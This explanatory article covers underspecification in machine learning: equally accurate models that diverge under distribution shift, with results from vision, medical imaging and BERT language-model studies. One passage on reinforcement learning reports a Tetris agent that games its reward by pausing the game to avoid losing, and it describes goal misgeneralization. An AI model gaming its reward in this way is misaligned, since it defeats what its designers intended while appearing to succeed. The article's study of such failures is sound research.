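# Underspecification in machine learning: models that agree in training and diverge in deployment

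## What does it mean for training data to underspecify a model?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on the usual tests but behave differently once conditions change. The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underspecification is a key reason systems fail after release. Engineers usually pick a model by its test score and treat models with the same score as interchangeable. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account by D'Amour and Heller (2021), describes the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their procedure enforces.

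"Underspecification" is now also used for a separate subject, instructions that leave out something an AI agent needs to know. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), for example, measures what software agents do with vague requests.

### Predictors and held-out tests

Most machine learning starts from examples. To build a program that recognises skin cancer, engineers gather photographs of skin lesions with their correct diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers match the diagnoses. The result is a predictor, a function that takes an input (a photograph) and gives an output (a diagnosis). The training pipeline is everything that went into producing the predictor, including the data, the architecture (the form of the function before its parameters are set), the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the random seed that fixes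 their starting values and the order of the examples, and validation, the final check on whether the predictor is any good.

Engineers hold back some examples from training to use for validation, because a predictor could match the examples it was trained on by memorising them. They treat all their examples as random draws from one source, the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every input that their way of collecting data could produce. A high score on the held-out examples is then good evidence of how the predictor will perform on further inputs from that distribution. By itself, the score is no evidence of how it will perform on inputs that the distribution never produces. Such inputs occur in practice, for example when a hospital buys a new camera or a clinic opens in another country. A difference between the situations met in training and those met in deployment is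 called distribution shift.

### The equally good set

Held-out performance has a precise counterpart. Let $F$ be the function class, meaning every function that the architecture can express under some setting of its parameters, and let a loss $L$ measure how bad an answer is (1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one will do). The expected loss of a predictor $f$ is its average loss over the training distribution $P$:

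$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

The equally good set contains every predictor whose expected loss is near the minimum:

$$F^* = \{\, f \in F : R(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, a difference in loss too small to be a reason for choosing one predictor over another. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined a nearly identical set, but measured the tolerance from the loss of a reference model, such as a decision rule already in use in an emergency room, instead of from the best attainable loss.

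Because $R$ averages over the whole distribution, $F^*$ is the set of models that would remain even after training on unlimited data from that distribution. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return models from $F^*$ that differ in some way that matters.

Training data can underspecify a model in the same way that a system of equations can have too few independent equations to determine its unknowns. The equation $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, including (3, 7) and (10, 0). Adding $2x + 2y = 20$ rules none of them out, because it is the same constraint. Adding $x - y = 4$ leaves only $x = 7$ and $y = 3$. Similarly, a million more training examples can add no new constraint on the model, while a modest number of the right kind can rule out the alternatives.

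A pipeline still returns one particular member of $F^*$. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one fitting predictor over another, and the architecture and the optimizer both contribute to it. The outcome can also depend partly on things nobody thinks of as decisions; D'Amour and Heller mention the seed, the order of the data and even the hardware.

### Colour and shape

Suppose the task is to sort blocks into two bins. Every block in the training data is either a red circle, which belongs in bin A, or a blue square, which belongs in bin B. A rule that uses only colour sorts all of these blocks correctly, and so does a rule that uses only shape.

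| Block | Share of training data | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | half | A | A |
| Blue square | half | B | B |
| Red square | none | A | B |
| Blue circle | none | B | A |

Both rules score 100% in training and on any held-out test, so both belong to $F^*$. Red squares and blue circles are the distinguishing cases, the inputs on which the two rules lead to different behaviour. The designer may have meant shape, but another designer could have meant colour and used exactly the same training data.

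In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of deep neural network (DNN) on simple figures in three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together in the training set, so any one of them was enough to get every label right. The researchers then tested the networks on all combinations of these cues, including those left out of training. When colour determined the correct answer, the networks scored close to 100%. When any other cue did, two of the three architectures scored about a third, which is what a rule based only on colour would score with three classes. The third architecture picked up a little of the other cues.

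Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking of cues. Reruns show only those members of $F^*$ that the pipeline's inductive bias tends to reach, so someone who compared only these runs might well have concluded that nothing was ambiguous. Scimeca and colleagues also produced networks that followed the neglected cues, by training them on every combination. Any network that follows one of those cues perfectly also fits the original training set perfectly, so the rules based on those cues were in $F^*$ too.

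### Coverage

The block data lack coverage. A training distribution has coverage (statisticians call it positivity) when it gives the distinguishing cases non-zero probability, and here red squares and blue circles have probability zero. This problem is different from having too few examples. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference exact for a class of causal models. Some combinations of circumstances have not appeared yet, but a larger sample will include them. The data source never produces other combinations, and for those the paper proves a lower bound on the error of every learning method that relies on such data alone.

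Suppose two candidate rules both fit all the data but disagree on a fraction $d$ of new situations. Wherever they disagree, the learner's answer must differ from at least one of them, so its rates of disagreement with the two rules add up to at least $d$. It therefore disagrees with at least one rule on at least $d/2$ of new situations, and that rule could be the true one. This bound does not depend on the size of the dataset. In the blocks example, the colour and shape rules disagree on every distinguishing case, so $d = 1$ on those cases and no learner can guarantee an error rate below $1/2$.

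In another experiment from the same paper, each image showed three handwritten digits, and the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no held-out errors. The researchers then edited single digits so that hue could vary independently of shape, and the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. A rule based only on hue would have differed from those labels just as often.

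Training data can include some distinguishing cases and still underspecify the model. Suppose the designer intended the shape rule, and distinguishing cases make up a fraction $p$ of the training distribution. The shape rule then has an error rate of zero and the colour rule an error rate of $p$, so the colour rule is excluded from $F^*$ only when $p$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A few blue circles among a million blocks may not be enough to exclude it.

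### Overfitting and structural conflict

Held-out tests are meant to catch overfitting, the more familiar way for a predictor to fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by where they work. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on held-out ones. A shortcut works on both but fails when the distribution shifts. The intended rule still works after the shift.

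"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels. A plain fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the figures moved. A convolutional network applies the same operations at every position in the image, an inductive bias that would have ruled out the position shortcut when the training data could not.

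Some failures under distribution shift involve no ambiguity. Surgeons sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with purple ink. If the marks appear mostly beside melanomas, the ink carries information that the lesion itself may not, and the most accurate predictor on that distribution has to use it. Every member of $F^*$ then relies on ink and will do badly in a clinic where the staff mark every lesion or none. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a structural conflict between training and deployment as distinct from underspecification. Let $G$ be the predictors in $F$ that would behave acceptably in deployment. In a structural conflict, $F^*$ and $G$ have no member in common, so every acceptable predictor falls outside the tolerance on held-out accuracy. In the underspecified case, $F^*$ contains members of $G$ alongside other predictors, so some acceptable predictors are within the tolerance, but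 the data lack the coverage needed to identify them.

It can be hard to tell whether a real failure is structural or due to underspecification, and the ink case is an example. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of 130 lesions with and without ink. The network's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when ink was present. The paper suggests that the cause was a surplus of marked melanomas among the training images, which sounds structural. Yet when the researchers cropped the ink away, the network cleared 97.2% of the moles and caught all 23 melanomas, so in these pictures, at least, the lesion alone carried nearly all the information. Perhaps a predictor that ignored ink would also have come within $\varepsilon$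 of the best on the training distribution, in which case the failure was one of underspecification. The errors of a single network can't settle the question, which requires comparing the lowest loss attainable with the cue to the lowest attainable without it.

The term "shortcut learning" covers both situations. A shortcut is a case of underspecification only when another rule would have scored equally well. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. If knowing the hospital adds information that the rest of the scan lacks, this example is closer to the structural case.

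### Rashomon and predictive multiplicity

The underlying observation predates deep learning. The statistician Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. Choosing five explanatory variables out of thirty allows about 140,000 regressions. Many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) recalls noticing only after the large study of underspecification that Breiman had already run a small version of it. D'Amour loosely compares the effect to a lack of identification in causal inference, where many causal models are compatible with the same observed distribution.

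Breiman worried about explanations, while Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied predictions in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They use "predictive multiplicity" to mean that competing models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same people. On a well-known dataset for predicting reoffending, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of competing model.

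Predictive multiplicity is close to underspecification, but training data can underspecify a model even when the predictive multiplicity measured on that data is zero. With two labels, a pair of classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So if the best classifier has error rate $R$ and its competitor at most $R + \varepsilon$, they disagree on at most $2R + \varepsilon$ of the data, and this limit shrinks as accuracy improves. The colour and shape rules make no errors on the training data, so they never disagree there, but they disagree about every block outside it.

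Modern networks still often disagree on data from the training distribution. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical imaging networks in groups of fifty that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a significance test could separate only two networks from the best of their group. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell group to 50% for one breast ultrasound group. The breast ultrasound networks may not have been equally good, since accuracy varied by as much as 16% between networks that the test could not tell apart, and a larger test set might have shown some of them to be worse. Where bigger networks raised accuracy, disagreement fell, roughly as the bound would suggest.

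### Agents and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains systems that act, and it has its own vocabulary. The agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulation. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer's reward function computes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which plays the part that the predictor plays elsewhere. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

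$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return across the training environments. Here, the equally good set contains the policies whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable.

The distinction between structural conflict and underspecification also applies to agents trained by reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game to avoid losing. This is a structural conflict, because the reward itself favoured something the designer did not want. In a case of underspecification, an agent might be rewarded for reaching an object that is always both red and round in training. Policies of seeking red things and seeking round things then earn the same return, and one of them may be exactly what the designer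 wanted. If the agent later competently pursues the wrong object, researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

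## How differently do equally accurate models behave under new conditions?

D'Amour and colleagues begin with an epidemic forecasting model simple enough to check by hand. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered groups, and two numbers determine how people move between them. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $D$ is the average number of days an infected person stays infectious.

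$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early in the epidemic $S/N$ is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Case counts from this period determine that difference but not the individual values of $\beta$ and $D$. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ ($0.3 - 0.1$) and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ ($0.7 - 0.5$). Either way, infections double about every three and a half days.

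The two epidemics diverge later. Let $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom an early case goes on to infect. Infections peak when each case is just replacing itself, which happens when $S/N = 1/R_0$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

$$\text{peak} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

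In the first epidemic, $R_0$ is 3 and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, $R_0$ is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%. A city of a million people would have to choose between planning for 300,000 simultaneous infections and planning for 45,000.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the form of the model was correct and only the two parameters were unknown. They fitted the parameters by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. In practice, epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as data on how long patients carry the virus.

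### The retraining protocol

The alternatives in the epidemic model are easy to write down because every pair with the same $\beta - 1/D$ fits equally well. Nobody can list the members of $F^*$ for a network with millions of parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues sample a few. They train the same network many times, changing only a detail that ought not to matter, usually the random seed. After confirming that the resulting predictors perform nearly equally well on held-out data, they run stress tests on all of them. These are evaluations designed to probe behaviour that held-out data do not test.

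Some of these tests are stratified, meaning they split ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compare performance between them. Shifted tests use inputs from another distribution, such as blurred photographs or scans from a new camera. Contrastive tests alter one feature of a single input and check whether the output changes when it should not. For example, if a program rates how similar "a man is walking" is to "a doctor is walking", its rating should not change much when "man" becomes "woman".

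A spread in stress-test scores is evidence of underspecification only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be large compared with either the spread in held-out scores or known differences between architectures. Second, the stress-test scores should be hard to predict from the held-out scores. If the predictors that do best on the stress test are the ones that did slightly better on held-out data, they were never equally good, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ was too large. Third, the differences must be systematic, rather than due to which examples the test happened to include.

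The protocol measures the spread in accuracy across retrained predictors, rather than the average fall, because a structural conflict should harm them all in much the same way. If predictors with equal held-out scores differ under new conditions, some doing well and others badly, the training data did not force the bad behaviour.

### Results in vision, medicine and language

The table gives the main results from D'Amour and colleagues, whose experiments date from 2020. SD is the standard deviation across the retrained predictors.

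| Task | Predictors compared | Held-out performance | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 seeds | 75.9% correct, SD 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, SD 2.4 points |
| The same task, larger pre-trained network (BiT) | 30 fine-tuning runs | 86.2% correct, SD 0.1 points | Changed contrast: 46.2% correct, SD 1.9 points |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 choices of genetic variants | Nearly equal error on British participants | Rank correlation of only 0.135 between errors on British and "non-British" participants |
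| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 10 fine-tuning seeds | Small spread | Unseen type of camera: larger spread (p = 0.007) |
| Classifying skin conditions | 10 fine-tuning seeds | Small spread | Larger spread within some skin types, partly within sampling noise |
| Rating sentence similarity (BERT) | 100 fine-tuning runs | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations 0.3 to 0.7 |
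| Predicting acute kidney injury | 15 runs, with three types of recurrent unit | Score of 34.6 to 36.6 | Changed timing and selection of lab tests: lower scores, more widely spread |

The photographs come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.4 points means that the best and worst of the fifty networks differ by roughly ten points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness, and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Networks from the same pipeline can therefore respond similarly to one kind of change and very differently to another.

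Training on more data did not remove the problem. BiT had already been trained on some 300 million images before the researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the smaller ImageNet set. It was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test reported. Its spread was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points) but larger on ObjectNet (0.5 points) and on images with changed contrast. ResNet-50 got only 9% of the contrast images right, so its fifty versions could not differ much in accuracy.

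The genetic risk scores are linear models, so this failure isn't limited to deep learning. Many genetic variants tend to occur together in clusters, and it is hard to tell which one in a cluster affects the trait, so geneticists keep one representative of each. The choice of representative made almost no difference to the error in the British data. It mattered more in the other population, perhaps because a variant that occurs with the causal one in one population may not do so in another. The usual rule for picking representatives did slightly better than random picks on British participants and no better on the others.

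Among the seven experiments, the two on medical images offer the weakest evidence. The fifth camera, which was not used in training, supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set, although D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this in their significance test. They also compared two of the networks closely and found that their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four training cameras, but clearly differed in accuracy on the fifth. For skin conditions, they tested whether the spread within each of four skin types exceeded what random groups of the same size would show. Only type IV had a p-value below 0.05 (0.03), which is weak evidence given that they tested four types.

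The language experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge sentence similarity. Their test compared how similar each predictor rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to a sentence about someone in a particular occupation, such as a nurse. The difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each occupation closely in some runs and only loosely in others. How closely it did so was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a predictor could be accurate without relying on the stereotype.

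Part of the variation came from the random seed used in pretraining. On a public benchmark of social stereotypes, the scores of the five versions of BERT spanned 3.35 points. This was a wider range than that of the top six models on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. A comparison based on one version of each model could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

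The kidney experiment tested how much the predictors relied on hospital routine. A blood test taken at an unusual hour often means that a doctor is already worried, but this pattern may differ in another hospital. The researchers moved patients' records to other times of day and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. On the altered records, two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. The researchers also trained a version without timestamps, and it performed equally well on held-out data. This is good evidence against a structural conflict over the timestamps, since at least one predictor in $F^*$ did not use them.

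D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five BERTs on another language task and ran about a dozen stress tests for different shortcuts. The resulting models' scores on one test were usually only weakly correlated with their scores on another, except where two tests measured the same ability.

### One hundred runs of one language model

That other task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It provides perhaps the clearest case of the effect. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on this task. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

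In their training set, MNLI, the second sentence usually follows from the first when every word of the second also appears in the first. A model can use this pattern as a shortcut, but it fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS stress test consists of sentence pairs designed to distinguish models that rely on this shortcut, or on two related ones, from models that use syntax correctly.

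On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of examples on average. On pairs that swap subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered a distinction that people find trivial. Most copies did far worse than guessing because they followed the shortcut, and the average accuracy was 19%.

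The copies seem to have reached different solutions, rather than different points on the way to the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 copies. Training can be pictured as moving downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. The copies that handled overlapping words relatively well lay in one basin, and those that ignored word order lay in another.

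### Noise between runs

Some differences between equally accurate models may mean nothing, since any two training runs differ a little and researchers who look at many tests will find some meaningless differences. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged 94.4% on the test set with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some exceeded 95% by chance.

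Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so almost all of their apparent advantage was luck. The errors behaved like independent coin flips, each image having its own probability $q_i$ that a fresh run gets it wrong. In that case the variance of the test score across runs is

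$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of what Jordan observed. After removing this part, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

This is a concern for anyone who compares seeds on a small test set, and it is one reason to be cautious about the results for skin types, but it does not explain the larger spreads. With 50,000 pixelated images, the random choice of images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points, and D'Amour and colleagues found 2.4.

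Jordan's own experiments on distribution shift gave similar results. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test distribution. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, the standard deviation was 0.257 points even after the same correction, so one would expect every 50 networks to include a pair more than a point apart. Jordan could not explain why the variance appears with the shift. Still, the two findings are consistent. If reruns have almost the same true accuracy on held-out data, then it is right to treat them as equally good, as the protocol does, and the differences that remain under a shift need another explanation.

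Repeated training runs are not always equally accurate. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small dataset of paraphrases, its true held-out accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. A difference between such runs on a stress test would be weak evidence of underspecification.

### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Studies that compare many different models pose a more serious challenge. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a transformation (the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$) that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line. In eight of the ten shifts they list as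 showing this trend, the line accounted for more than 97% of the variance. Training for longer, adding data of the same kind or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Models were usually less accurate after the shift, by an amount that could be predicted from their original accuracy.

If that were the general rule, held-out accuracy would be a good guide to behaviour under new conditions, and underspecification would matter much less. But even when accuracy after a shift closely follows held-out accuracy across a wide range of models, models with the same held-out accuracy can still differ. Suppose that a collection of models has a standard deviation of 10 points in held-out accuracy, and that accuracy after a shift matches it except for deviations of about 1 point. Held-out accuracy then accounts for 99% of the variance in accuracy after the shift, but it accounts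 for none of the remaining differences of about a point between models that scored the same on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues studied how large such differences can be, which is a separate question from whether models with higher held-out accuracy also do better elsewhere, the one Miller and colleagues asked.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the point $y\mu$, in a space of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift changes $\mu$ to $a\mu + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $c\sigma$. For the same classifier, this gives

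$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + \frac{b}{c\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line. The second depends on the particular classifier, but it is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction.

The result therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to how the classifiers differ. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the opposite case for a simple kind of network whose first layer is random. Any two such networks have practically the same held-out error, yet someone who knows one network's random weights can choose a small shift that triples its error and barely affects the other's. Real shifts presumably lie between these extremes. A change of scanner isn't chosen to target a particular network, but it may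 well alter the features that some networks rely on and others don't.

Miller and colleagues found such a case themselves in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals that stain and scan their samples differently. The task is to detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Heavy data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

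### Better on held-out data, worse elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely and found that held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital can also move in opposite directions. ("ID" and "OOD" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They took ten networks with different seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital.

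The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so the team also trained batches of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of held-out accuracy and made the falling trend much clearer, but they also showed a rising trend. Apparently, accuracy at the new hospital first improves with held-out accuracy, then declines as the classifier adapts too closely to the training hospitals.

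Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of how they chose their models. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the falling trends disappeared. The remaining models formed the vertical line that an earlier large survey had reported for this dataset, with equal held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. Many researchers also pick their final model by held-out accuracy, which, where the trend is falling, discards the models that would have done best after the shift.

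The team found negative correlations, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that label noise combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

An inverse correlation is a sign of structural conflict, which Teney and colleagues treat as distinct from underspecification. In practice, the boundary between the two depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a predictor is very slightly less accurate on held-out data but much more accurate at the new hospital, most people would still count it among the equally good predictors. But nothing in the pipeline favors that predictor, and a strict enough selection rule would slightly disfavor it.

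It is hard to judge how common each pattern is, because the answer depends on which shifts researchers have measured. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the NICO++ benchmark's creators measured the shifts in older datasets and found only a narrow range. Mild shifts are also a standard explanation for the straight lines.

A related line of work tries to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One of the methods builds on the straight-line pattern and estimates models' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruptions such as added noise, which earlier papers usually used for testing, but generally failed on the natural shifts that deployment is likely to bring.

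### Shared wrong choices

The seed experiments all measure how much one pipeline's results vary between runs. This variation can be much smaller than the full range of $F^*$, as with the networks that favoured colour in run after run. Suppose a stress-test question has two possible answers, and a fresh training run gets it wrong with probability $q$. Two independent runs then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is largest when $q$ is one half and zero when every run is right or every run is wrong.

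Besides swapped subjects and objects, McCoy and colleagues tested the hundred BERTs on passive sentences, such as whether "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers" (it doesn't). No copy scored above 4% on these pairs, and the average was 1%, so two copies disagreed on at most about 2% of them on average. Anyone who looked only for variation between copies would have flagged the swapped sentences and missed the passives, where the failure was worse. A model that read passives correctly would presumably score at least as well on MNLI, but none of the hundred runs proves that such a model exists.

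Experiments on recognising sameness come closer to such a proof. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned pre-trained image networks to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. The networks that learned from photographs of real objects scored 100% on new photographs. On pairs of abstract squiggles their median score across five seeds was 50%, which is chance, and the seeds did not split into good and bad ones. (A badly placed decision threshold explains some of this failure, but not all of it.)

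The same architecture, fine-tuned on squiggles instead, had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and 96.7% on photographs. So some parameter settings handle both kinds of picture, and they come within about three points of the best score on photographs without any fine-tuning on photographs. A little of that fine-tuning might well have closed the gap. If so, the networks trained on photographs could also have learned a rule that works on both, but none of the five seeds produced one.

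Four of the five squiggle-trained networks, each trained from a different seed, scored nearly 100% on every type of picture, and the fifth did far worse. The median score doesn't reflect the poor result, but a team that trained only one network would have had about a one in five chance of getting the bad one.

How much a pipeline's models vary between random seeds can depend on the architecture. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained six types of network, 100 times each, on artificial data that fitted two different rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run. With other types, some runs strongly favoured one rule and some the other. Because the data were equally ambiguous for all six types, the variation between seeds did not measure that ambiguity.

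Varying more than the seed reveals more of $F^*$. On Camelyon17, different types of model still performed very differently at the new hospital after Miller and colleagues averaged each type over ten runs, so the differences can't have come from the seeds alone. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method understates the problem because it varies only the seed. They expect that changing the optimizer, the batch size and other routine settings would uncover many more equally good predictors.

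Even varied models may make the same mistakes. Teney and colleagues point out that convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways, despite their different architectures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models on image questions where a misleading association suggests the wrong answer. The best model got 37.9% right. The models may have made different errors, but because all of them scored low, switching from one to another would have offered little protection.

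The protocol can therefore confirm underspecification but cannot rule it out. If reruns with equal held-out performance behave differently under a well-designed stress test, and the difference exceeds sampling noise, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail together, the cause could be a structural conflict, or it could be an inductive bias that leads the pipeline to the same bad member of $F^*$ each time. More reruns cannot distinguish between these explanations. Finding a single predictor that passes the stress test with equally good held-out performance would rule out a structural conflict, even if the pipeline never returns that predictor by default.

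## What decides which of the fitting models training returns?

For a small enough model, we can calculate exactly which member of $F^*$ training will return. In the earlier example of red circles and blue squares, let the label $s$ be $+1$ for bin A and $-1$ for bin B. The predictor receives two numbers for each block, $2s$ for its colour and $s$ for its shape, so colour is the stronger cue. It multiplies the colour number by a weight $w_1$ and the shape number by a weight $w_2$, adds the results, and picks bin A if the sum is positive.

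On every training block the output is $s(2w_1 + w_2)$. Half the squared difference between output and label is therefore

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

This is zero whenever $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so the rules that fit perfectly form a line:

$$w = (0.4,\ 0.2) + t\,(1,\ -2)$$

At $t = 0.1$ the weights are (0.5, 0) and the predictor uses only colour. At $t = -0.4$ they are (0, 1) and it uses only shape.

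Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is $(2w_1 + w_2 - 1)(2, 1)$. Every step is a multiple of (2, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −2), so training brings the weights to the line without moving them along it. The value of $t = (w_1 - 2w_2)/5$ therefore stays constant throughout training and depends only on the starting weights.

A red square shows whether a predictor follows colour or shape. Its input is (2, −1), and a perfectly fitting predictor gives it the output $0.6 + 4t$. The predictor classifies the square by colour if this output is positive ($t > -0.15$) and by shape if it is negative.

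| Starting weights | $t$ | Final weights | Output for a red square | Winning cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | Colour |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | Colour |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.2 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | Shape |

This model has both a systematic bias and a dependence on the seed. Suppose the pipeline draws each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1, only about one run in 2,500 ends up following shape, but if it is 1, more than a third do on the same data.

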